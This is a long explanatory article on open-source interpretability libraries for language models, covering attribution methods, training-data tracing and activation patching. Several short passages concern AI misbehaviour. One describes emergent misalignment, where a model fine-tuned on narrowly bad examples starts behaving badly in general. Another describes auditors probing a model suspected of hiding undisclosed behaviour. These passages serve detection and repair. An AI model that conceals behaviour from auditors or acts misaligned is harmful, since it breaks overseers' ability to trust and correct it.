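# Open-source libraries for interpretability and safety work on language models, and how far they help practitioners act

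## What the libraries do and what makes a result actionable

Interpretability libraries are software packages for examining and changing the calculations inside a neural network. Many work on language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model learns its behaviour from training data, so nobody can find the reason for a particular answer in its source code. Interpretability researchers look for such reasons in the numbers the model computes to produce an answer. Open-source libraries implement these researchers' methods in code that anyone may download, read and alter.

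Practitioners, the people who build, deploy, audit or rely on a model, come to these libraries with practical problems. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a library of the same name, lists debugging, bias detection and safety among them. An engineer may want to know why a support bot invents refund rules, or an auditor may suspect that a model hides a behaviour its developer never disclosed. Even a well-written library helps them only if someone can turn its output into a decision.

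### One prompt inside a model

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* feeds the unfinished sentence "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" to the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The sentence yields ten tokens. "Alice" becomes 14862, the final "her" 607, and "is" 318 both times.

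Each of these numbers picks out a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, from a table that the model learned in training. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the start of what researchers call the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "her" can pick up something from "aunt" and "mother". The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

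x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus every block's contribution. A last matrix turns the last token's final vector into 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token, which a person would expect to be "sister". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each score splits into the same kind of sum, with a separate term for every component. A library can therefore report how much one part of a model contributed to one word's score.

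An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at some layer while it processes a token. The states of the residual stream and the outputs of the blocks are both activations. For the Alice sentence, the residual stream alone has thirteen states per token, counting the starting one. That comes to 99,840 numbers for nine words, in a model that is tiny by current standards.

Some of these numbers can be read fairly directly. The notebook applies the last matrix before the first layer, a technique researchers call the logit lens. The best matches for the final token are "her", "herself" and "hers", so at that point the vector still represents the input word. By the end it has to represent the next one. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, from a course on interpretability, follows that change with a different prompt, "Miles Davis plays the". The best match goes from "thing" to "jazz",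 then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet".

These libraries need access to a model's parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as GPT-2 and read its activations, but companies that sell access to a model through an online interface normally return only its output. Even when researchers can download a model, they often study a weak one. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found in *NNsight and NDIF* that 60.6% of the interpretability papers in their sample that appeared after February 2023 were on models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much better open-weight models existed by then.

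### What people wrote by hand

The usual way to read or replace an activation while a model is running is with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the computation. PyTorch is a widely used programming framework for neural networks. According to its reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a hook registered this way runs each time any module (a named part of the network) has computed its output. If the hook returns a new value, that value replaces the output. PyTorch offers this all-modules version only for debugging and profiling, and researchers usually attach their hooks to one module at a time.

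Early interpretability work relied on such hand-made hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show one experiment written both by hand and with their library, NNsight. It runs Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons, single numbers inside one feed-forward block, to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie". The hand-written version takes six lines of code, which define a function that overwrites the three numbers, attach it to the right module, convert the prompt to tokens, run the model and detach the function. If the researcher forgets to detach it, the change affects every later run. The NNsight version takes three lines, which open a block around the run, assign the new value and save the output.

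Three lines is a small saving, and the comparison comes from the library's own developers. A stronger argument for libraries is that they help prevent and catch mistakes. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that models from different families use different names for the same parts. The layers are under `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and under `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a hook written for one breaks on the other. Other differences cause errors without a crash. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, the library most open-weight models run on, changed the container in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he gives no count. His library, nnterp, gives the parts uniform names and tests every model as it loads, checking that outputs have the expected shapes and that an intervention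 changes the output. It caught the Transformers problem on the first day. Dumas calls these tests sanity checks and says they may miss subtler bugs.

### From question to decision

The work starts before any library is involved, with a question about how a model behaves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), written for researchers, gives the good example of asking why a model invents facts when answering medical queries, in order to make it do so less. That question identifies the decision its answer would inform, whereas "We analyze attention patterns" only names a method. Six steps follow.

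1. Load the model. The practitioner gets the weights onto a machine and wraps them so that hooks have somewhere to attach. This can be the costly part, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory. NDIF, the service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built alongside NNsight, lets people send experiments to large models that already run elsewhere.
2. Capture the activations on chosen prompts. In version 3 of TransformerLens, a long-standing library for this kind of work, a single call named `run_with_cache` returns the model's output together with its activations.
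3. Analyse what came back. Attribution gives each input token, or each training example, a score for its contribution to the output. Other methods train a small classifier on the activations (a probe), or rewrite them as a few labelled features with a sparse autoencoder.
4. Intervene. This means changing an activation, running the model again and comparing, whether by patching in a value from another run or by steering, which adds a vector to push behaviour one way. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, has typical numbers. GPT-2 gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93 after "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and about 0.1 once random noise corrupts the tokens for "Eiffel".
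5. Check the result. Does it hold on other prompts and other models? Did the intervention damage anything else, and would a simpler method have found the same thing?
6. Decide. Someone retrains the model, delays its release, sends certain queries to a human, or overrides an answer.

Analysis and intervention need separate steps because people easily confuse them. *reward-lens* (2026), the paper on a library for reward models (networks that score a language model's answers during its training), describes a recurring failure in which people observe a contribution and then report it as a cause. To guard against this, the library returns observed contributions and measured effects as two different types of object. The Northeastern course gives an example where the difference matters. When a model translates French into Chinese, its middle layers decode to English words. This does not show that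 the model thinks in English, because the decoding matrix was trained mostly on English and may be biased towards English words. Only an intervention could show that the model uses those words to reach its answer. Interventions can also mislead. As Ferrando and colleagues note, later components sometimes compensate for the change, and this can make an important part look unimportant.

Others divide the work differently. Zhang and colleagues use the three stages in their title, and Interpreto uses four for its concept-based explanations: collect activations, fit a set of concepts to them, label the concepts, and score how much each one affects the output. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline ends in a modified model and Interpreto's in a list of scores. Neither includes a step where a person looks at the result and decides what to do, such as holding back a release. Of the six steps, the libraries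 do most of the work in the first four and part of the checking, while people still supply the question and make the decision.

### Where libraries sit among safety tools

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works on four kinds of unsafe output: invented facts, harmful answers (including those users get by tricking the model, known as jailbreaking), bias, and leaks of private data. It groups the methods by the stage they examine, which may be the model's training, the input tokens, the internal computation, or the model's explanations of itself. For each stage, it lists the safety measures that build on the methods and the tools that put them into practice.

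At the input stage, a finding leads directly to a fix. A method finds the tokens that trigger a jailbreak, and a filter removes them. For the internal computation, a probe finds a direction in the activations associated with harmful answers, and steering moves the model away from it. The link between finding and fix is weakest at training. Methods exist for tracing a bad output to particular training examples, and LLM Attributor displays the results visually, but Lee and colleagues found that such tracing had rarely been used to make models safer. Earlier attempts to remove the offending data and retrain used small models and addressed problems other than safety.

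The survey's section on tools groups libraries under easing implementation, separately from interactive programs that visualize training data, tokens, activations or neurons. Lee and colleagues name four libraries. Captum attributes a PyTorch model's outputs to its inputs and internal parts, and Inseq does similar work for models that generate text. LogIX traces outputs to training data. LLM Reasoners supports step-by-step reasoning, which belongs to the survey's last stage. Oddly, the list omits TransformerLens and NNsight, which are mainly for studying internal computation, the stage the survey covers at greatest length.

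The map shows where a library could be useful, but not that any has been, because Lee and colleagues made no quantitative comparisons and describe actionability as an open research question.

### When a result counts as actionable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that draws in part on discussions at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. It calls interpretability work actionable when the resulting insights into a model shape the actions people take to reach goals outside interpretability. It defines actions as decisions that people make in response to the insights and would not otherwise have made.

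The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a developer reads a probe's output and retrains a model that was due for retraining anyway, the probe changed nothing. Usually nobody can observe what would have happened without the insight, so the nearest substitute is to try easier methods on the same problem. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary ones, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and not only with each other.

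A result can be more or less actionable along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the action is specified, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to an exact procedure with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation with measured outcomes outside interpretability.

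One line of research has moved from the bottom to the top of both scales, concreteness and validation. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the text call up stored content, but they recommended no particular action. Kevin Meng and colleagues built on this in 2022 with a method for editing individual facts in a model's weights, and tested it. In between, Orgad and colleagues place work that proposes a definite action without testing it, such as some methods for verifying scientific models so that people can trust their predictions. They describe no work with high validation and low concreteness, which makes sense because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

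Some of their success stories only loosely fit the definition. One is a system that cuts costs by up to 98% by sending each query to a cheap or an expensive model, depending on how uncertain the answer is. They concede in an appendix that it uses a separate scoring function and no interpretability technique as such. Another pairs GPT-4 with a rule-based program to extract data from medical reports, and radiologists could rely on it because they could audit the steps. GPT-4's weights are not public, so no library for reading activations could have contributed. The example is better evidence for transparent systems in general than for these tools.

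Researchers also disagree over whether actionability is the right standard. David Bau, one of NNsight's developers, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that not every paper must lead to action. Others hold that safety is the only goal worth counting, while Orgad and colleagues also count better performance. Under their definition, a finding that only makes a model cheaper to run is as actionable as one that exposes a hidden behaviour.

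### Different people need different outputs

Orgad and colleagues tie each kind of action to the people who would take it:

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
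| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Validate the model's reasoning; refine workflows | Explanations tied to features of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an answer | Reasons in plain language; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Suppose a hospital's model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details when it makes clinical predictions, which activation patching may be able to reveal. To fix this, the developer needs to know which components carry the information and which training examples led the model to use it. An auditor needs to know how often it happens, for which groups of patients, and whether it breaks a rule. The clinician needs to know whether the recommendation for one particular patient is based on the symptoms. A chart of attribution scores by layer would give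 the developer somewhere to start but would be almost no use to the auditor or the clinician.

The table probably puts auditors too far from developers. Someone who checks a hospital's compliance may want a summary, but an auditor who suspects a model is hiding something has to look inside it. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Claude during a safety audit, a case that Orgad and colleagues rate high on both dimensions.

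For clinicians, the obstacle is often the form of the explanation. In Orgad and colleagues' example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and they cannot learn this from a picture of which pixels were active. Even an entirely faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately reflects what the model computes, can be useless to a doctor who is legally liable for the decision. Orgad and colleagues also say that people outside the field rarely adopt these methods partly because they need to understand a model's internals and know specialised libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight.

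## Attribution libraries

Attribution to inputs requires less knowledge of a model's internals than the other methods in these libraries. A support engineer or a clinician can read a score for each word of a prompt without knowing what a layer is. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) divides attribution methods into two families. Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs, so they need only the model's output probabilities, not its parameters. Gradient methods need access to the parameters to compute derivatives.

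### Changing the input

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which Captum calls feature ablation. Let F be a number read off the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let x be the input. The user also picks a baseline, a neutral stand-in for each part of the input. Then:

score of part i = F(x) − F(x with part i replaced by its baseline)

Occlusion scores each input by how much the output drops when that input is set to its baseline. In the toy model F = 3a + 2ab, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, the output is 5. Setting a to 0 lowers the output to 0, so a scores 5. Setting b to 0 lowers it to 3, so b scores 2. The term 2ab vanishes when either input is 0, so occlusion credits it in full to both, and the scores add up to 7 instead of 5.

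Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide such terms among the parts. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If a is added first it contributes 3, and if it is added after b it contributes 5, so its score is 4. Likewise, b contributes 0 or 2 and scores 1, so the scores now total 5. The exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the parts, more than a million for 20 parts, so libraries sample some of the orders instead. LIME, another common method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

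With text, it is hard to choose a baseline to replace the original words. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". If a library replaces only the token "Palm", the result is a city that does not exist, and the model may be reacting to the nonsense. Captum therefore lets users mark "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with "Seattle". Users can also link the city to the state, so that Seattle is not paired with Florida, and the name to the pronoun.

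Using sampled Shapley values, Miglani and colleagues found that "Palm Coast" added 1.08 to the log-probability of golf as a hobby, which roughly triples its probability. The name "Dave" raised the log-probability of golf by 0.47 and lowered that of cooking by 0.45, and "His" had effects in the same directions. One sentence cannot establish gender bias, but it gives a developer a specific hypothesis to test by swapping names across many prompts.

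### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. Tokens cannot change slightly, so libraries take the gradient with respect to the numbers in each token's starting vector and combine the results into one score per token, commonly by multiplying each gradient by its input number and adding up the products. In the toy model, the gradients at the input are 3 + 2b = 5 and 2a = 2, so the scores are 5 and 2, the same overshoot as occlusion.

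Gradients can also miss an input entirely. Suppose a model's output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole output. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the reasons researchers developed integrated gradients. That method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

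score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the toy model, a and b both equal α along this line. The gradient for a is 3 + 2α, which averages 4 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for b is 2α, which averages 1. The scores are 4 and 1, which sum to the output of 5. They always sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

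Software cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a real model, so it averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Sampling the toy model only at α = 0 and α = 0.5 gives scores of 3.5 and 0.5, which sum to 4 instead of 5. Captum can return this shortfall as a "convergence delta", and its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page for release 0.9.0 suggests using more steps when the delta is large. A small delta does not show that the baseline is sensible. With a baseline of 0 for a and 1 for b, the toy model's scores become 5 and 0, which also sum to exactly 5.

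### Five libraries

Captum, from researchers at Meta, covers both families and has separate classes that adapt them to text generation. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, these classes attribute the log-probability of an answer, which the user supplies or the model generates, to the input. LIME and KernelSHAP give scores only for the answer as a whole, while the other methods also give scores for each token in the answer.

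Inseq (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) specialises in text generation. A classifier makes one prediction, so one score per input token is enough, but a generated answer is a series of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Inseq therefore produces a matrix with a score for every pair of input and output tokens. Most of its attribution methods come from Captum. Users can also run contrastive attribution, for example to see which words led a translation model to write "he" rather than "she". Version 0.6.0 added ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a language model and so avoids some of the problems with baselines (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of inseq*). Gitpedia lists a further release, 0.7.0, from February 2026.

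SHAP, which uses a Shapley-based method, accepts a Hugging Face text model directly and groups parts of the input to reduce the number of runs. Version 0.52.0 came out in May (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). ferret handles only classifiers. As described in *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), it included four explanation methods, six metrics for comparing them, and datasets in which people had highlighted the words that justified a label. Interpreto offers four perturbation and six gradient methods for both classification and generation, and has a separate module for concepts in activations.

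| Library | Classification | Generation | Word-level scores | Built-in faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Yes | Yes | If the user defines words as units | Yes |
| Inseq | No | Yes | By merging token scores | No |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | No dedicated setting | No |
| ferret | Yes | No | No, scores tokens | Yes, three |
| Interpreto | Yes | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes, two |

The developers of ferret and Interpreto each published a comparison of attribution libraries that gave their own library full marks, so these comparisons need some care. *Interpreto* lists no other library as letting users choose the size of the text unit to score, but Captum's users can score a phrase and Inseq can merge the pieces of a split word. Attanasio and colleagues, who developed ferret, reported that Captum had no evaluation procedures, although *Captum* (2020), the paper that introduced it,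 had already described a set of metrics.

An explanation usually takes seconds. *Interpreto* reports that perturbation methods typically need 10 to 100 forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), while gradient methods need 5 to 20 gradient computations. Occlusion would need eleven passes for the ten-token sentence about Alice's aunt, one for the original and one for each token. A 2,000-token system prompt would need 2,001, or 21 if the user scored it as twenty paragraphs. Long answers require more computation. By default, Captum feeds an answer through the model one token at a time, as in real generation. Users can switch to a single pass, which is faster but may change the numbers slightly.

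### Which scores to believe

Developers trying to fix a model need correct scores more than fast ones, and different methods often disagree. Attanasio and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the review "Great movie for a great nap!", which it rated positive with 92% probability. SHAP assigned 0.35 to each "great" and nothing to "nap". LIME assigned −0.07 and −0.24 to the two "greats", and its highest score, 0.17, to "nap". A developer who trusted SHAP would conclude that the model reacts to "great" regardless of context and might add sarcastic reviews to the training data, while one who trusted LIME would investigate why the model treats "nap" as positive.

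Deletion and insertion tests offer a way to choose between attributions. A deletion test removes words from the input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. Faithful scores make the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds words in the same order, so a larger area is better. In the toy model, removing a first takes the output from 5 to 0, while removing b first takes it only to 3. Adding a first raises the output to 3, while adding b first leaves it at 0. Both tests therefore favour ranking a above b.

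ferret uses close relatives of these tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. ferret averages each over cut-offs from the top 10% of tokens to all of them, after discarding tokens with negative scores. For the film review, SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.09, where lower is better, against 0.01 and 0.53 for LIME. That supports the explanation based on "great". It is a single sentence, though, and the follow-up on hate speech averaged only ten.

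Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the scores, so they treat occlusion's 5 and 2 the same as integrated gradients' 4 and 1. They also produce the same kind of broken text that makes occlusion unreliable, which probably gives perturbation methods an advantage. That advantage is explicit in ferret's third faithfulness metric, which measures how well a method's ranking agrees with the ranking from removing one token at a time. For the film review, one version of integrated gradients scored best on that metric (0.52) and worst on sufficiency (1.00).

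Even two methods that pass every test give scores in different units. Captum by default explains log-probabilities, Interpreto explains the raw scores before the softmax, and Attanasio and colleagues measured changes in probability. Inseq's default for gradient methods turns each token's scores into a single positive number and rescales these numbers to sum to one at each output step. If each toy input were a token, 4 and 1 would become 0.8 and 0.2, and so would 4 and −1, so users couldn't tell whether a token supported the answer or counted against it. The sizes of scores from different libraries therefore can't be compared directly. Users can sensibly compare rankings, or scores from one method with the same baseline, target and rescaling.

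Attribution sometimes adds little to a simpler measurement. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "he/she is a(n) ...", each with a different occupation, into English. Turkish uses one pronoun for both, and the model chose "she" only five times. Some attribution scores correlated with each occupation's gender imbalance in US labour statistics, with rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. The strongest correlation, −0.44, came from the difference in probability between the two pronouns, which requires no attribution.

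Accurate attributions can also draw attention away from a fault. *Interpreto* describes a hypothetical practitioner debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look reasonable, but the predictions are wrong because the data sources number the emotion labels differently, which scores on the input words could not have revealed.

### Tracing an output to its training data

Some faults lie in the data a model learned from, and for these the useful question is which training examples produced a given behaviour. The direct way to answer it is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, which nobody can afford to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that has already finished training. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, write the estimate as:

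influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients of the model's error on the training example and on the output under study. They are taken with respect to the model's parameters, whereas the previous methods use gradients with respect to the input. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the error curves as the parameters change. Multiplying H⁻¹ by g_train estimates how far the parameters would shift without that example. Multiplying the result by g_test estimates how much that shift would affect the output.

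Attribution is difficult for large models because the gradients and the Hessian are so big. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 GB at half precision. Storing one for every 512-token passage in a billion tokens of text would take about 30 petabytes. The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters. EK-FAC was the best method that could run at this scale when Choe and colleagues wrote. It approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices, but it still has to recompute every training gradient for each new batch of questions.

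Their library, LogIX, stores a compressed version of each gradient instead. A random matrix P projects it onto a few thousand dimensions, and the formula becomes:

influence = (P g_test)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_train)

An ordinary projection matrix P for this model would take 128 terabytes. LoGra, the projection method inside LogIX, avoids storing a matrix that large by using the structure of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two short vectors, the activation that enters the layer and the error signal that comes back to its output. LoGra compresses these two vectors separately and then multiplies them, so it never has to store the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing each vector to 64 numbers reduces 16.8 million gradient entries to 4,096. The projection matrices then take about 1 gigabyte in total.

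Choe and colleagues tested LogIX on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text and one A100 graphics card. LogIX compared 79,004 pairs of training and test examples a second, against 12.2 for EK-FAC, and used 15 GB of graphics memory instead of 75 GB. It needed more disk space, 3.5 terabytes against 89 GB. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours to handle 256 outputs. At the speeds they report, LogIX would take about 59 hours to store the compressed gradients and under two hours to make the comparisons. That is nearly 200 times faster for the first batch, and later batches would be about 6,500 times faster because the gradients are already on disk.

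The method was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in tests on small models, which Choe and colleagues could retrain hundreds of times to check the results. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they could only judge whether the top-ranked texts resembled the output. One plausible match was an article on lucid dreaming for an answer about a product that manipulates dreams. With Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model, several matches had no visible connection to the output.

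The method also needs the training data, which Meta has not published for Llama 3. Choe and colleagues assumed that it included most of the web text they used. If a passage was not in the training data, its score describes what the model might have learned from it, which is no basis for deciding what to delete. Most people who download an open-weight model also lack its original training data, but they can still trace behaviour to data they used for fine-tuning.

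### Libraries since LogIX

Captum supports this kind of attribution too, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* describes a slow, exact influence calculation that researchers can use to check faster ones. Specialised libraries have since become faster and more accurate. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, appeared in June 2026 with three methods that had no open-source implementation before. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and then retrained it 400 times on different selections of the data. They checked how well the attribution scores predicted each retrained model's results, with 1 as a perfect match:

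| Method | Correlation with retraining | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | Differentiates through the whole training run |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | Does so approximately, from a few checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | Influence function on the final model |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | Influence function with compressed gradients |

The low figures for EK-FAC and TrackStar matter because people with only the final model can use these methods but not MAGIC or SOURCE, which need saved states from training. Llama and Qwen come without these states, and Quirke and colleagues note that for those models MAGIC and SOURCE work only on the user's own fine-tuning. They recommend MAGIC for tasks that demand high accuracy, such as removing dangerous biological knowledge from a dataset.

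The newest library, dattri-LLM, dates from September 2026. Users wrap a single statement around an otherwise unchanged training loop, and the library records gradients as the loop runs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that it averaged 3.8 times LogIX's speed on two influence methods and ran on models of up to 110 billion parameters. Their paper links to code on GitHub, but they promise an official release once a venue accepts the paper.

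Liu and colleagues also used attribution to select data during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to make it better at summarising dialogues. At each step they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients agreed least with those of the summarising task. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the target text, ended at 5.11, compared with 6.31 when they used all the data.

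Quirke and colleagues describe two attempts to make models safer with this kind of tracing. Lee and colleagues had found such attempts to be rare. In one, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biosecurity text, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential. Its error on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Random removal is a weak baseline, since a keyword filter would presumably beat it too.

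Jaburi and colleagues used Bergson in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples starts to behave badly in general. No loss function directly measures this behaviour, so they had a second language model grade the first one's answers, then used Bergson to trace the grades back to training examples. Filtering out those examples reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more. A developer who already has a good classifier may therefore gain little from attribution. Attribution is more useful when the bad behaviour is easy to recognise in a model's answers but nobody knows what to look for in the data.

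## Libraries for reading and changing activations

Input attribution can show that the word "Spain" determined an answer, but not where in the model this happened. Developers who want to repair a fault, or auditors who suspect a model is hiding something, often need to know where. Another group of libraries lets them read and change the activations between input and output.

One small experiment is enough to compare these libraries. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". A model that knows the capitals scores "Madrid" above "Rome" after the first prompt and the reverse after the second. The aim is to find where in the model the country's name affects the answer.

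### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with that from another run, to see what it causes. PyTorch calls a forward hook with a module, its inputs and the output it has just computed, and this is enough to do the experiment by hand:

1. Run the Spanish prompt (the clean run). A hook on layer 6 copies the residual stream's vector for "Spain" into a variable and returns nothing, so the run continues as normal.
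2. Run the Italian prompt (the corrupted run) without a hook and record the scores.
3. Run the Italian prompt again. This time the hook returns the output with the stored vector in place of the one for "Italy", and every later layer computes with it. Earlier layers have already finished, so nothing changes there.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits both prompts into five tokens with the country fourth, so the vectors match by position. If one country took two tokens, the user would have to decide which vector replaces which.

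The usual way to measure the effect is the logit difference, here the score for "Madrid" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The clean model gives "Madrid" about 20 times the probability of "Rome", while the corrupted model gives "Rome" nearly three times the probability of "Madrid". Replacing one vector makes "Madrid" more likely again, at about seven times the probability of "Rome". A share of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 would mean that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

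The same information passes through layer after layer, so the shares of neighbouring layers add up to far more than 1, and a share of 0.75 at layer 6 doesn't mean that the layer holds three quarters of the knowledge. Patching the country's vector before the first layer gives exactly 1, because that vector is the only difference between the prompts. Repeating the experiment at every layer and token is more informative, and takes 60 patched runs for these five tokens in the smallest GPT-2. Typically the share at the country token is high in early layers and falls later, while the share at the last token rises. The layers where this happens carry the country's identity to the place where the model predicts the next word.

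### Choosing the prompts, the direction and the metric

*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, is mostly about what conclusions patching results can support. In most situations, they prefer patching to ablation, which deletes an activation, for example by setting it to zero. The model may never produce a vector of zeros in normal use, so a collapse in performance after zeroing an activation can simply reflect the strange input to the later layers.

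They also advise testing a range of corrupted prompts, because different ones give different information. Swapping Spain for Italy reveals the parts of the model that track the country, but not the parts that detect that the question is about a capital, since those do the same thing in both runs. Changing the prompt to "The language of Spain is" would reveal them.

Users can patch in two directions. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether those activations are enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the original activations are necessary. The results can differ sharply. Suppose one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) supplies the country and another supplies the relation "capital", and the corrupted prompt is "The language of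 Italy is". Denoising only the country head gives "Spanish", not "Madrid", so the head looks unimportant. Noising it in the clean run gives "Rome", so it looks essential. The opposite happens when a model has a backup for a component, because noising the main one has little effect if the backup takes over.

The choice of metric also affects the result, and Heimersheim and Nanda devote much of the guide to the pitfalls of different metrics. If "Madrid" and "Rome" were the only two possible answers, the logit differences in the example would correspond to probabilities for "Madrid" of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88. The recovered share measured in probabilities would then be about 0.9, even though the model and the patch are the same. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which makes a partial recovery look almost complete. Logit differences avoid this, but they can't distinguish a patch that raises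 "Madrid" from one that lowers "Rome".

### TransformerLens and its redesign

According to the documentation of graphpatch, a smaller patching library, PyTorch's own hooks give access only to the inputs and outputs of modules, so anyone who wants a value from the middle of a module has to rewrite the model's code. One such value is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others.

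Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found little open-source software for studying a model's internals. Until version 3, the library loaded each model's weights into one transformer implementation of its own instead of running the original model's code. This implementation had named hook points on the intermediate values, so a patch that a researcher wrote for GPT-2 also worked on Llama with a change of model name.

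This uniformity took a lot of work to maintain. Larson (2026) explains in the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, that contributors had to rewrite every new architecture in the shared form, and any divergence from the Hugging Face original was a potential bug. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, with version 2.0 covering roughly two dozen model families.

TransformerLens 3.0, from April 2026, wraps the original Hugging Face model in an adapter. The adapter records where each architecture's embedding, attention, feed-forward and normalisation parts are, and attaches hook points with the same names to each part across architectures. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of one implementation per model. The release covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including some that are not ordinary transformers, such as Mamba. By mid-2026 the library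 had passed 50 architecture families. Larson is working on a tool that has Claude draft new adapters.

The 9,000 models are those that the adapters should fit. The project publishes a table of the models it has verified from end to end, using a test suite that compares each adapter's output with the original's. It is worth looking a model up there before relying on a result. The standard suite doesn't run on Mamba because it assumes a transformer's layout, so the developers wrote 81 separate tests.

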